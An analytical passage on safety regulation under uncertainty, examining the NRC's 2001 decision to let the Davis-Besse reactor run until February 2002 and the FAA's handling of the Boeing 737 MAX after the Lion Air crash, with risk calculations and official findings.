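The change of question reversed the burden of proof. An engineer who didn't know how badly the nozzles had cracked could object when asked the first question but had no grounds to object when asked the second. Under the reasonable assurance standard, that ignorance counts against running the plant, and the NRC had told FirstEnergy so three weeks earlier. The consultants traced the reversal to the arbitrary deadline. Once FirstEnergy challenged the deadline, NRC officials felt they had to prove the plant was dangerous, when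 the company should have had to show it was safe.

On 30 November the staff told the commissioners' assistants that Davis-Besse probably no longer met even the first principle. They also thought that one of its three barriers was probably degraded and its safety margins reduced, and that nobody could monitor the nozzles until the inspection. A status report from the same day acknowledged that the risk might exceed the normal guidelines but concluded that it was not undue. The NRC formally accepted FirstEnergy's offer on 4 December.

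The NRC kept no record of the 28 November meeting and didn't send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002, which left its motive open to dispute. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy money. In their reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the commissioners called most of the findings unfair. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, and did not necessarily question it, given how little the NRC had known. It recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, saying its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and its most senior managers would decide the rest.

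### The risk estimate

Some of the officials who supported the delay relied on an estimate of core damage frequency, the yearly chance that an accident damages the reactor's fuel. The NRC calculated how much the cracks added to it by multiplying two numbers:

- the chance that a nozzle would break off in a year, 2 × 10⁻², or 1 in 50;
- the chance that the fuel would then suffer damage, 2.7 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 370.

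The product is 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 18,500. The second number came from FirstEnergy, and a national laboratory's study for the NRC had given almost the same figure.

The first number is much less well supported. FirstEnergy had put the chance of losing a nozzle at about 2.6 × 10⁻³ a year. NRC staff trusted the company's past inspections less and, with the same assumptions about crack growth, estimated 3.4 × 10⁻², about 13 times as high. One of them, Jin Chung, then lowered this to 2 × 10⁻² to make it a best estimate instead of a cautious one. In 2004 the agency could not explain the adjustment any further to GAO's consultants, who had spoken to about a dozen people involved in the decision and found no agreement on where the number had come from.

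The NRC next converted the yearly figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ into a chance for the extra seven weeks, and got 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. It should have got 7 × 10⁻⁶, because the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February are 0.13 of a year. According to a GAO footnote, the NRC treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, and then cut this to 5 × 10⁻⁶ "to account for uncertainties", which is an odd reason to lower a risk estimate. The consultants describe the step as rounding 7 down to 5.

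The plant failed the guidelines with or without the rounding. Under the guide that the staff had borrowed, the NRC would not normally approve a change that added 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year or more to the core damage frequency. The estimate was more than five times that limit. Another guide, for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules, suggested a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole period. The NRC's figure was ten times that limit, and the correctly prorated figure was 14 times. This second guide fits the case less well because it mainly concerns equipment that is out of service for short periods. GAO used it because an NRC official had cited it to defend the decision.

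Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, was more lenient. It permitted a risk of this size if the owner took steps to manage it, and ruled out anything above 1 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was half that limit, but only because of the two downward adjustments. With the original 3.4 × 10⁻² and a full 47 days, the estimate would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

In 2004 the NRC offered a new defence, that the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ applied to an average over the year and the cracks would add no risk once the plant had shut down. Averaged over twelve months, the increase was about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is within the range that the NRC may approve after further analysis. The consultants compared this to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10. A short exposure is less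 dangerous than a long one, as the NRC said, but the seven-week figure already accounts for that. GAO also found no evidence of the averaging argument before February 2004.

The NRC could have defended its decision better by comparing the expected damage with the cost of a shutdown, but it didn't. Suppose core damage would do $100 billion of harm, the figure used earlier for a reactor accident. That is probably too high, because the NRC put the chance of a large early release of radioactivity at only 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even so, with a 7 × 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage, the expected damage is $700,000. FirstEnergy had spent about $23 million on replacement power during a 42-day outage in 2000, or roughly $550,000 a day. At that price, 47 days of shutdown would have cost about $26 million. The order would have been worth its cost only if the estimated chance of core damage was nearly 40 times too low.

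The case for the order therefore depended on how reliable the estimate was. NRC staff told the consultants that it was accurate to within a factor of two or three, but they had not analyzed its uncertainty. At the briefing on 30 November they had presented a range from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the top of which is more than 100 times the bottom. Yet even the top is only 2.4 times the figure they used. Greater caution about the cracks would not have changed the result of the cost comparison, though including a danger missing from the calculation could have.

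Officials also disagreed about how much the number mattered. Some told GAO they had accepted the February date largely because of it, while one said he had ignored it. Another had favoured the order because he thought the crack data were too poor to show that the chance of losing a nozzle was low enough. Sheron told the consultants that he used such figures as a "calibration point" and gave them little weight unless they were wildly extreme.

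### What FirstEnergy offered in return

The early shutdown did more for safety than anything else in the deal because it cut the time the plant would run past 31 December from 90 days to 47. FirstEnergy also promised three compensatory measures and estimated what percentage of the risk each would remove. NRC staff doubted two of them.

FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, and claimed a 16 per cent reduction because cracks grow more slowly in cooler metal. Allen Hiser of the NRC calculated that the change would slow a crack by about 0.8 degrees of arc a month, or less than two degrees over two months. Some cracks at Oconee had extended about 165 degrees around the nozzle. One official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature could do little in seven weeks.

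Hiser's figure also gives some support to the delay. If 0.8 degrees was 16 per cent of the monthly growth, a crack was lengthening by about 5 degrees a month, and seven more weeks would hardly matter if it was small. But nobody knew whether Davis-Besse had a crack that was already close to breaking the nozzle, in which case those weeks might matter a great deal.

The NRC took the "dedicated operator" more seriously. According to the plant's risk studies, about 80 per cent of the risk of core damage after a nozzle broke came from the chance that operators would fail to switch the pumps to the water at the bottom of the building. FirstEnergy said it would assign an operator solely to this task and claimed this would reduce the risk by 17 per cent. GAO found that NRC staff considered this a significant improvement when they accepted the deal.

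On 7 December, three days after the formal acceptance, Christine Lipa of the NRC reported that inspectors at the plant had since learned FirstEnergy was not adding anybody to the shift. Each day it would brief one existing operator without an NRC licence, who would still go on rounds and do other work. Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, wrote on 13 December that the whole control room crew would already be concentrating on the switch. The most the extra operator could add was "another pair of eyes", and Parry could not imagine a significant gain in safety. Chung defended the measure on 19 December, arguing that the briefing and a checklist would reduce mistakes and delay. The NRC let the agreement stand, although this benefit, while plausible, was much smaller than the one the staff had believed they were getting.

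FirstEnergy claimed another 17 per cent for the remaining measure, which was to postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps until the shutdown. A pump that workers have taken apart can't help in an emergency, while skipping seven weeks of upkeep probably does little harm. This weakens Gunter and Lochbaum's objection that postponing maintenance could hardly be a safety measure when the industry and the NRC had long defended maintenance on running reactors as harmless or even beneficial.

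Even by FirstEnergy's own estimates, the measures were not enough to satisfy the guidelines. If all three reductions were real and independent, together they would multiply the risk by 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.84, or 0.58. The yearly increase would fall from 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, still three times the limit. The seven-week risk would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit for a temporary relaxation. GAO found no sign that the NRC had formally analysed how the measures affected any of the five principles.

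### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy stopped the reactor on 16 February 2002 and began inspecting the nozzles, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. By 27 February it had found cracks through the walls of three of them. On 5 March a machine repairing nozzle 3, one of the three, suddenly turned 15 degrees. Workers found the nozzle leaning against its neighbour because part of the steel that should have held it was gone. The next day they washed away the boric acid and saw a cavity in the lid.

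After sending a special inspection team, NRC (2002) reported that the cavity was five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. Acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of structural steel. Only the lid's stainless steel inner lining, between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick, still held back the water there, and it had bulged upward by about an eighth of an inch. Its designers had meant the lining to resist corrosion, not to hold the pressure. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and the repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

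The danger that the NRC and FirstEnergy had spent the autumn discussing turned out to be fairly mild. Inspectors found only one crack running around a nozzle, and it went about halfway through the wall. The cracks that had caused the damage ran lengthwise, and the NRC's risk estimate had ignored that kind because it seldom breaks a nozzle. FirstEnergy's calculation also left out the four nozzles at the centre of the lid, because its engineers thought those nozzles could not crack in the dangerous direction. The company had also failed to examine these four in all three earlier inspections. All three nozzles with cracks right through their walls were among them, including the one with the crack running around it.

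Nobody has established how close the lining came to bursting. In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for 2 to 13 months after 16 February before the lid failed. A study commissioned by FirstEnergy calculated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000 pounds per square inch, over twice the operating pressure of 2,185. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a spare lid with a similar hollow cut into it, and GAO's consultants learned that the lining had burst at 2,000 pounds per square inch in one test and 2,700 in the other.

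The corrosion could easily have raised the risk enough to reverse the cost comparison. Suppose the lining had a one-in-ten chance of bursting during the seven weeks, and the emergency systems would have coped as well as they would after the loss of a nozzle. The chance of core damage would then have been 0.1 × 2.7 × 10⁻³, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. That is nearly 40 times the prorated estimate and about high enough to justify the cost of the order. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but the Oak Ridge results make it hard to dismiss.

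The NRC's analysts left corrosion out because they believed that water escaping at 600°F would turn to steam at once and leave dry, harmless crystals of boric acid. Some of the acid stays wet, however, and becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. Laboratory tests had shown that it could eat away about four inches of steel a year. An internal NRC memo had concluded in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid but would take at least six to nine years to threaten it.

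Signs had also appeared at the plant. From late 1998 to May 2001 FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, which it had seldom needed to do before. In 1999 rust particles appeared in the filters of the radiation monitors. A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling he had shown an NRC inspector at the plant photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant at the time. When NRC headquarters was calculating the risk in the autumn of 2001, it apparently never asked the inspectors at Davis-Besse what they had seen.

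## Davis-Besse: the dispute over whether money drove the decision

On 30 December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported that the agency had let Davis-Besse run until February largely to spare FirstEnergy money. An inspector general works inside a US agency but investigates it independently and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Nine days later the NRC's commissioners rejected his conclusion and told him he had done "a significant disservice" by publishing it. Bell's investigators had interviewed the officials who made the decision, and several of them talked openly about cost. Regulators who decide against a shutdown rarely leave such testimony, so the dispute is worth studying closely.

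The Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum's organisation, had prompted the inquiry by complaining that the NRC let the plant run despite signs of cracking. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (Bell, 2002), the inspector general examined why the NRC had dropped its draft order, leaving the causes of the corrosion to other investigators. He made five findings. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, responded to all five on behalf of the commissioners, who accepted only part of one.

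| What Bell found | How Meserve replied |
|---|---|
| A desire to lessen the financial impact on FirstEnergy drove the delay "in large part". This suited the NRC's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens but defeated the purpose of its bulletin. | Incorrect. The staff first agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running until 16 February. |
| The 31 December deadline had no scientific basis. Staff got caught up in defending it, although they had already concluded that they could not assure safety without an inspection. | Misleading. FirstEnergy was going to inspect the nozzles in any case, and the bulletin let owners justify a later date. |
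| The NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. | Incorrect. An order needs no such proof, and the staff had not based their draft on a proven leak. |
| Samuel Collins, who headed the reactor office, sent up a strongly argued order but later said he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. | No senior official remembers Collins raising that doubt. The NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified another date. |
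| The staff accepted FirstEnergy's precautions without fully understanding them or recording their analysis. | Partly correct. The staff should have written down their reasons, but the misunderstanding did not affect their assessment of the risk. |

Meserve also said that criticising the decision because of the hole in the lid was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". Nobody deciding the case had known about the hole, and the nozzle cracks that FirstEnergy eventually found were within the range the staff had predicted. His objection is a fair reply to some of the press coverage, but Bell's findings concern what officials did with the information they had in November 2001.

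### The evidence about cost

The staff considered cost from the start. When they drafted the bulletin in the summer of 2001, they knew that owners with no outage planned would lose revenue and have to compete for a small number of inspection crews. They told Bell that they chose 31 December partly because five months seemed long enough to arrange an inspection without undue expense.

FirstEnergy's managers then told senior NRC officials that an autumn shutdown would be expensive, particularly because the plant would have to stop again a few months later to refuel. They also said that it might reduce the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. Radiation exposure was the only safety argument, and it is the only reason for the company's request that appears in the NRC's own history of the case, the *2002 Davis-Besse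 Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

According to an NRC memo of 21 November, the day the draft order went to the commissioners, FirstEnergy's president told Collins that shutting down before February would have a significant impact. The president said February would be easier because replacement fuel would be available by then. FirstEnergy later told the NRC that it could not start refuelling before 16 February because the fuel would not arrive sooner.

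Workers could have stopped the reactor and inspected its lid without new fuel, but the plant would then have had to sit idle until the fuel arrived or shut down twice. The agreed date, 16 February, was the earliest day FirstEnergy could shut down without that extra expense. NRC staff considered how far a crack might grow by then, but the date did not come from a calculation about cracks. The choice of date is the best evidence that cost shaped the outcome, because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own motives.

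Collins saw nothing wrong with considering cost. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", which it defined as requirements beyond those needed for reasonable assurance of safety. He told Bell that if the agency could reduce the burden and still maintain safety, "we should take that business case into consideration". Under the NRC's definition, officials may consider cost only after they have found reasonable assurance. The commissioners maintained that the staff had found reasonable assurance first.

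The sequence of events fits their account poorly. On 16 November Collins had signed a memo calling it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspections. Twelve days later the staff had learned nothing new about the condition of Davis-Besse's nozzles, but they did have a revised risk assessment from FirstEnergy and its offer of an earlier date and some precautions, one of which they had misunderstood. Results from other plants had also reassured them. Six of the reactors most at risk had reported by mid-November, and the NRC judged that none of the cracks was an immediate danger. But Collins signed his memo at about the same time as those results came in, so the results can't explain much of the change.

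The unanimous agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because the three objectors at the 28 November meeting joined it only after their manager changed the question. But Collins spoke to all three the next day, and they told him they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent, which NRC procedures allowed. They do not seem to have believed that the agency was gambling with public safety.

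Bell concluded that money was in large part why FirstEnergy sought the delay and why the NRC allowed it. He was plainly right about FirstEnergy, which would have had little reason to wait if a December shutdown had cost it nothing. The evidence supports a narrower claim about the NRC. Officials knew what a shutdown would cost, thought it proper to weigh that cost, and accepted a date that the company's costs had determined. No official told Bell that they had thought the reactor unsafe and let it run to save FirstEnergy money. Bell may still be right that money drove the NRC's decision in large part, but this is his inference, and nobody can test how the same officials would have decided if the shutdown had cost nothing.

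In its 2004 investigation, GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute Bell's conclusion about money. That doesn't clear the agency, which kept no record of the meeting where the matter was decided, or contradict Bell, who relied mainly on interviews. After the commissioners' attack, Bell repeated the finding to Congress in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* (2003).

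### How much proof the NRC wanted

Many NRC staff told Bell that they were unwilling to act against a company without absolute proof that it had broken a rule. GAO also concluded that the agency had set an unrealistically high standard of evidence, which only a shutdown could have satisfied. The commissioners were right that the law contained no such standard, and a senior NRC lawyer told Bell that his office had considered the draft order lawful. In its comments on GAO's draft report, NRC (2004) again denied that it had dropped the order because of any legal weakness.

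Collins, who would have signed the order, had told Bell, however, that he lacked a regulatory basis for it and had sent it up only to warn the commissioners that one might be necessary. Either he doubted at the time that he could defend the order, or he gave Bell a reason that had not influenced him. Nobody else Bell's investigators interviewed doubted that the order could be defended.

Fear of litigation may have mattered more than the law itself. One senior official said litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to position itself for "a guaranteed win" and was reluctant to act when a case was "gray". Others worried about the effects outside court. An engineer said an order would give an owner a "black eye", with bad local press and possibly a lower credit rating. A manager thought one would weaken confidence in the nuclear industry's ability to make the right decisions. These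 are also economic pressures, although they don't appear in any estimate of the cost of replacement power.

FirstEnergy had already removed the legal obstacle. Shortly before 21 November, its president told Collins that a telephone call, without an order, would be enough for the company to stop the reactor before 31 December if the NRC's technical staff were still not convinced that it could run safely until late March. Collins confirmed this to Bell. The NRC therefore didn't need to prove anything in court, or even to the company. Legal difficulty can't explain why nobody made the call, so the delay must have come mainly from a belief that the extra weeks were safe enough, the cost of stopping, or both.

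Assistants to the commissioners also questioned the deadline. They asked the staff why the plant would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December, and were not satisfied with the answers. Bell thought the staff had lost sight of a better argument, that they lacked assurance the plant was safe on any date until someone inspected the nozzles.

GAO recommended written guidance for shutdown decisions partly to address this confusion. The NRC replied that its existing rules were adequate. GAO agreed that they gave managers flexibility but said they did not provide enough structure or accountability. The lack of guidance also makes the motive harder to judge. No rule told officials how to weigh a danger they could not inspect, so an outsider cannot check the decision against one and may be unable to tell careful discretion from a concession to the owner's finances.

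The NRC disagreed with GAO most sharply over the risk figures. It said the yearly figure GAO had used was an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the uninspected reactor for a whole year. The NRC argued that unless analysts accounted for the fraction of the year the reactor would run, seven weeks of operation would appear as risky as twelve months.

That objection is partly reasonable, since a limit for permanent changes is a poor test of a temporary danger. But the NRC had no limit designed for a seven-week danger, and GAO found no sign that anyone making the decision had averaged the risk over the year.

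The NRC's account of how well the plant met the agency's five safety principles also became more favourable over time. On 30 November 2001, NRC staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the five. In the assessment it sent to FirstEnergy a year later, the NRC concluded that the plant had met four. It later told GAO that the fifth, on monitoring the nozzles, was irrelevant to a decision covering only six weeks.

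### What FirstEnergy hid

A stronger defence for the NRC was that FirstEnergy had lied to it. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary signed an agreement with federal prosecutors to avoid a criminal trial. According to the NRC's digest, the company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run past 31 December 2001. It agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects. In 2005 the NRC had separately proposed a $5.45 million fine, more than four times the record fine it had proposed over Peach Bottom.

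Prosecutors also charged three individuals. Juries convicted David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, two of the plant's former engineers, of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. They acquitted the third defendant, Rodney Cook. Geisen and Siemaszko each received three years' probation and fines of a few thousand dollars.

The $28 million penalty was only slightly more than the roughly $26 million that 47 days of replacement power would have cost. A company that worried only about the penalty and thought it had a good chance of escaping detection could therefore have expected to profit from the lie. The damaged lid cost far more, about $640 million, but FirstEnergy would have faced most of that bill even if it had told the truth in 2001. Its own investigation concluded that plant managers had emphasized production too much and safety too little, a spokesman told CBS News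 in *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Ten managers and executives left.

How much the lies changed the NRC's decision is less clear. The staff already distrusted FirstEnergy's evidence about cracks. They found its photographs too poor to justify an exception from the bulletin, and when they estimated the risk, they gave the company credit for its 1996 inspection of the lid but not for those of 1998 and 2000. The deception probably had more effect on how they judged the risk of corrosion. They believed workers had tried to clean the boric acid off the lid during earlier outages. At the six similar plants, leaking nozzles had left only small amounts of dry crystals, which had done no damage. The NRC told GAO that boric acid leaking onto a clean lid does not corrode it, though GAO pointed to laboratory tests in which the acid ate through steel quickly without built-up deposits.

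An NRC task force concluded that the agency might have discovered the leaks and the corrosion a few months earlier if it had had accurate information in autumn 2001. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC says it would have required a shutdown if it had known how badly the lid had corroded.

GAO accepted that companies must tell the truth but thought the NRC relied too heavily on their doing so. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions. Its inspection hours across the industry had also fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. At Peach Bottom, a single insider had told the NRC what years of inspections had missed, but from 1997 to 2001 the NRC received only ten allegations from people at Davis-Besse, against an average of 31 at other plants. A low number can mean that a plant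 has few problems, or that its workers don't feel free to report them.

FirstEnergy's position shows why the burden of proof matters. The company supplied most of the information about the cost of shutting down, including the fuel delivery and the threat to the winter power supply. It also supplied much of the information about the risk, including past inspection results and the chance of core damage after a nozzle broke. It stood to gain by exaggerating the cost and understating the risk, and the NRC could not inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running.

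A regulator in that position can protect itself by counting missing evidence against the owner. An owner with clear photographs of a clean lid will then produce them, so one that produces bad photographs probably has no better ones. NRC staff reasoned roughly this way until the meeting of 28 November.

### The later estimate of the danger

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the added chance of core damage in the year up to the February 2002 shutdown at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. The agency calls anything of 1 in 1,000 or more a "significant precursor". In 2001 it had estimated 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, less than a hundredth of the later figure.

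The analysts first estimated the chance that the lid would fail. They asked experts how big the cavity might have been a year before its discovery and how fast it might have grown. They then simulated many possible histories and compared each with the strength of the metal. They found a 17 per cent chance of a small leak during the year, 1.5 per cent for a medium one and 3 per cent for a large one, or about one in five in total.

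They then considered whether the emergency systems would have worked. In September 2002 FirstEnergy found that loose paint, insulation and other debris could have blocked the screen of the sump, the pit at the bottom of the reactor building that collects escaped water for the pumps. In October it found that debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps, a design fault as old as the plant. For a large leak, the analysts put the chance of a blocked sump at 0.2 and the chance that operators could not restore the flow at 0.8. The chance of core damage by this route was therefore

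0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

which is about four fifths of the total. Changing the assumptions about the sump alone moved the total between a few chances in 1,000 and several in 100.

Senator George Voinovich of Ohio complained at a hearing that officials had assured him the plant's safety systems would have prevented a major accident, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003). He had then read in a newspaper that a FirstEnergy engineer admitted the emergency cooling system "would not have worked as it's designed to work".

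Later analysis halved the estimated chance of losing a nozzle, from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 100. This partly vindicates the staff on the question they had debated. They had been cautious enough about cracks but had missed two larger dangers.

It also changes the cost comparison. If the risk was even throughout the year, the last 47 days accounted for about 13% of it, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. With an accident cost of $100 billion, the figure used earlier, the expected damage was $77 million, about three times the cost of the shutdown. With hindsight, the order would have been worth issuing. But that result depends heavily on the sump and the pumps, which nobody was discussing in November 2001. With the emergency systems working normally, the analysts found only that the corroded lid had added a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 over the year. The true figure would have to be about 20 times that threshold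 before the lid alone justified the order.

### What the NRC changed

Most of the reforms were meant to help the NRC discover problems sooner. The agency ordered owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect the whole surface of the lid and to test the nozzles for cracks before they leaked. It trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, set up a programme to collect and share lessons from other plants, including foreign ones, and began auditing owners every three years to check whether they were keeping their promises. In 2010 an inspection required by the NRC found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse again, this time before they had caused serious corrosion.

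The agency was slower to examine the attitudes of plant managers. GAO had recommended that it assess each owner's safety culture, meaning how far the people running a plant put safety first. The NRC refused in 2004 because it considered such judgements subjective and thought they would draw it into managing the plants. Its spokesman told CBS News in *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?* that the idea was "too subjective to have any real effect on safety performance". The NRC later began looking for signs of a weak safety culture in its inspections and performance reviews.

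The NRC did less to change how it decides whether to shut a plant. Its task force made 51 recommendations but left the question of shutdown decisions to the inspector general, and on that subject called only for better records and better checks on what owners said. In January 2003, in response to Bell's report, Meserve told the staff to document such decisions and make sure they understood an owner's precautions. The NRC eventually wrote an internal procedure, LIC-504, for deciding how to respond to newly discovered problems at running plants, which supplies some of the structure GAO had wanted.

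Since then, Congress and the president have pushed the NRC to give economic benefits more weight. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the agency to add to its mission statement a commitment to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act kept the standard of reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Donald Trump in May 2025, goes further. It directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's contribution to economic and national security, as well as safety, health and the environment, in its licensing and related regulatory work. It also gave the agency 18 months to overhaul its regulations.

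Neither text changes the test for an immediate shutdown order, and it is uncertain whether "related regulatory" work includes such orders. But they weaken the principle that cost comes second to safety, which both Bell and the commissioners relied on. In 2001, an NRC official worried about Ohio's winter electricity supply could properly consider it only after finding the plant safe enough to run. An official with the same worry today could describe the supply as one of the benefits the president has told the agency to consider. If another inspector general found that economic concerns had influenced a delay, the NRC could reply that it was following its instructions.

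## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019: two decisions to keep flying

The FAA twice let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots and waited for Boeing to change the software involved. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157, and the FAA waited three days before grounding the plane. The FAA had one wreck to study before its first decision and two before its second, whereas the NRC was arguing about cracks that nobody had seen at Davis-Besse.

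### How the software forced the nose down

The MAX was the fourth generation of the 737, which dated from 1967, and Boeing wanted it to feel like the previous one so that pilots would need little retraining. Its larger engines made that harder, because they could make the aircraft unstable when the nose was high. To correct for this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

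Two sensors near the aircraft's nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor's reading passed a limit while the wing flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS in normal flight. When the pilots corrected the tilt, MCAS could start again. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

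Pilots could stop MCAS by treating the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for. They would switch off the electric motor that tilts the stabiliser and then move the stabiliser by hand, which becomes much harder at high speed. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Congressional investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about that test, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and judged the FAA harshly, but they cite the documents and interviews behind their judgements.

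Airline pilots were at a further disadvantage because most had never heard of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

### A warning that didn't name MCAS

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to all operators of an aircraft type. It listed nine signs of a faulty sensor and required crews to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself and any of these signs appeared.

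FAA engineers had named MCAS in their draft directive, but a manager had them remove the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later defended the deletion, saying that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified for a society of human factors specialists, thought the directive was clearly insufficient. She told the committee that a failed sensor gives pilots quite different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which slows their diagnosis, and that the FAA should have required training. On 10 November Boeing described MCAS to the airlines, many of which had been asking about the crash.

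The directive was a compensatory measure like the "dedicated operator" at Davis-Besse, because it did not fix the defect and relied on people to react correctly when it appeared. Boeing expected to need it only briefly. On 27 November one of its officials told pilots at American Airlines that new software would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish".

### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December FAA staff finished estimating the danger using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's method for forecasting accidents from a known defect. They calculated that MCAS, if Boeing never changed it, would cause 15.4 fatal crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. They assumed that the fleet would number 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews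 would react correctly to an MCAS failure. The House committee puts the assumed life of the fleet at 30 years, and The Columbian at 30 to 40.

Critics usually describe this as a forecast of one crash every two or three years. That rate applies to the full fleet of 4,800, most of which did not exist yet. On the 30-year figure, the rate for a single aircraft was

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.000107 crashes a year

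or one crash for about every 9,350 years of flying by one aircraft. In March 2019 airlines had 387 of them. For a fleet of that size the forecast implied 0.041 crashes a year, or one every 24 years. A 40-year life would make it one every 32 years. If the fleet averaged only half of 4,800, because aircraft join and leave it gradually, it would be one every 12 years.

The FAA expected Boeing to finish the new software by July 2019, about eight months after the analysis. With 387 aircraft flying, the forecast implied about a 3 per cent chance of another crash in that time. The FAA could have believed it was accepting that risk, which is much less shocking than 15 crashes. The figure of 15, like the yearly figure at Davis-Besse, described a situation that nobody intended to allow.

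A 3 per cent chance of killing a planeload of people is still high for an airliner. Designers must normally show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew ten hours a day, the forecast was equivalent to about 29 crashes per billion hours. The FAA's rules for TARAM also required it to act on a result above 0.02, and the result of 15.4 was 770 times that. But the rules required only an airworthiness directive, which the agency had already issued.

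The fleet then crashed far more often than forecast. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, so about 240 were in service at the time of the first. If the fleet grew steadily from May 2017, when the MAX first carried passengers, it had flown roughly 280 aircraft-years by 10 March 2019. Two crashes in that time is one for every 140 aircraft-years, about 65 times the forecast rate. But the forecast was based on crews knowing about the directive, which came after the first crash. After the directive, the fleet flew a little over 100 aircraft-years and had one crash. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about one in 90.

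Such an event can happen by chance, so the crash alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. A rough calculation suggests that the assumption about crews is the most likely source of error. If the FAA calculated its crash rate by assuming that one in a hundred MCAS failures would end in a crash, it must have expected one failure for about every 93 aircraft-years, or three in the 280 that the fleet flew. There were three failures. A crew in Indonesia recovered from one, and the other two ended in crashes. This suggests that the FAA estimated the frequency of failures about right but was far too optimistic about how often pilots would recover. The evidence on frequency is limited, though, because two of the three failures happened to the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive flights, and the FAA already knew of them when it made the forecast.

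| Share of crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in eight months, with 387 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 75% |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had settled the same question in a different TARAM analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he picked 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle. Jones said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

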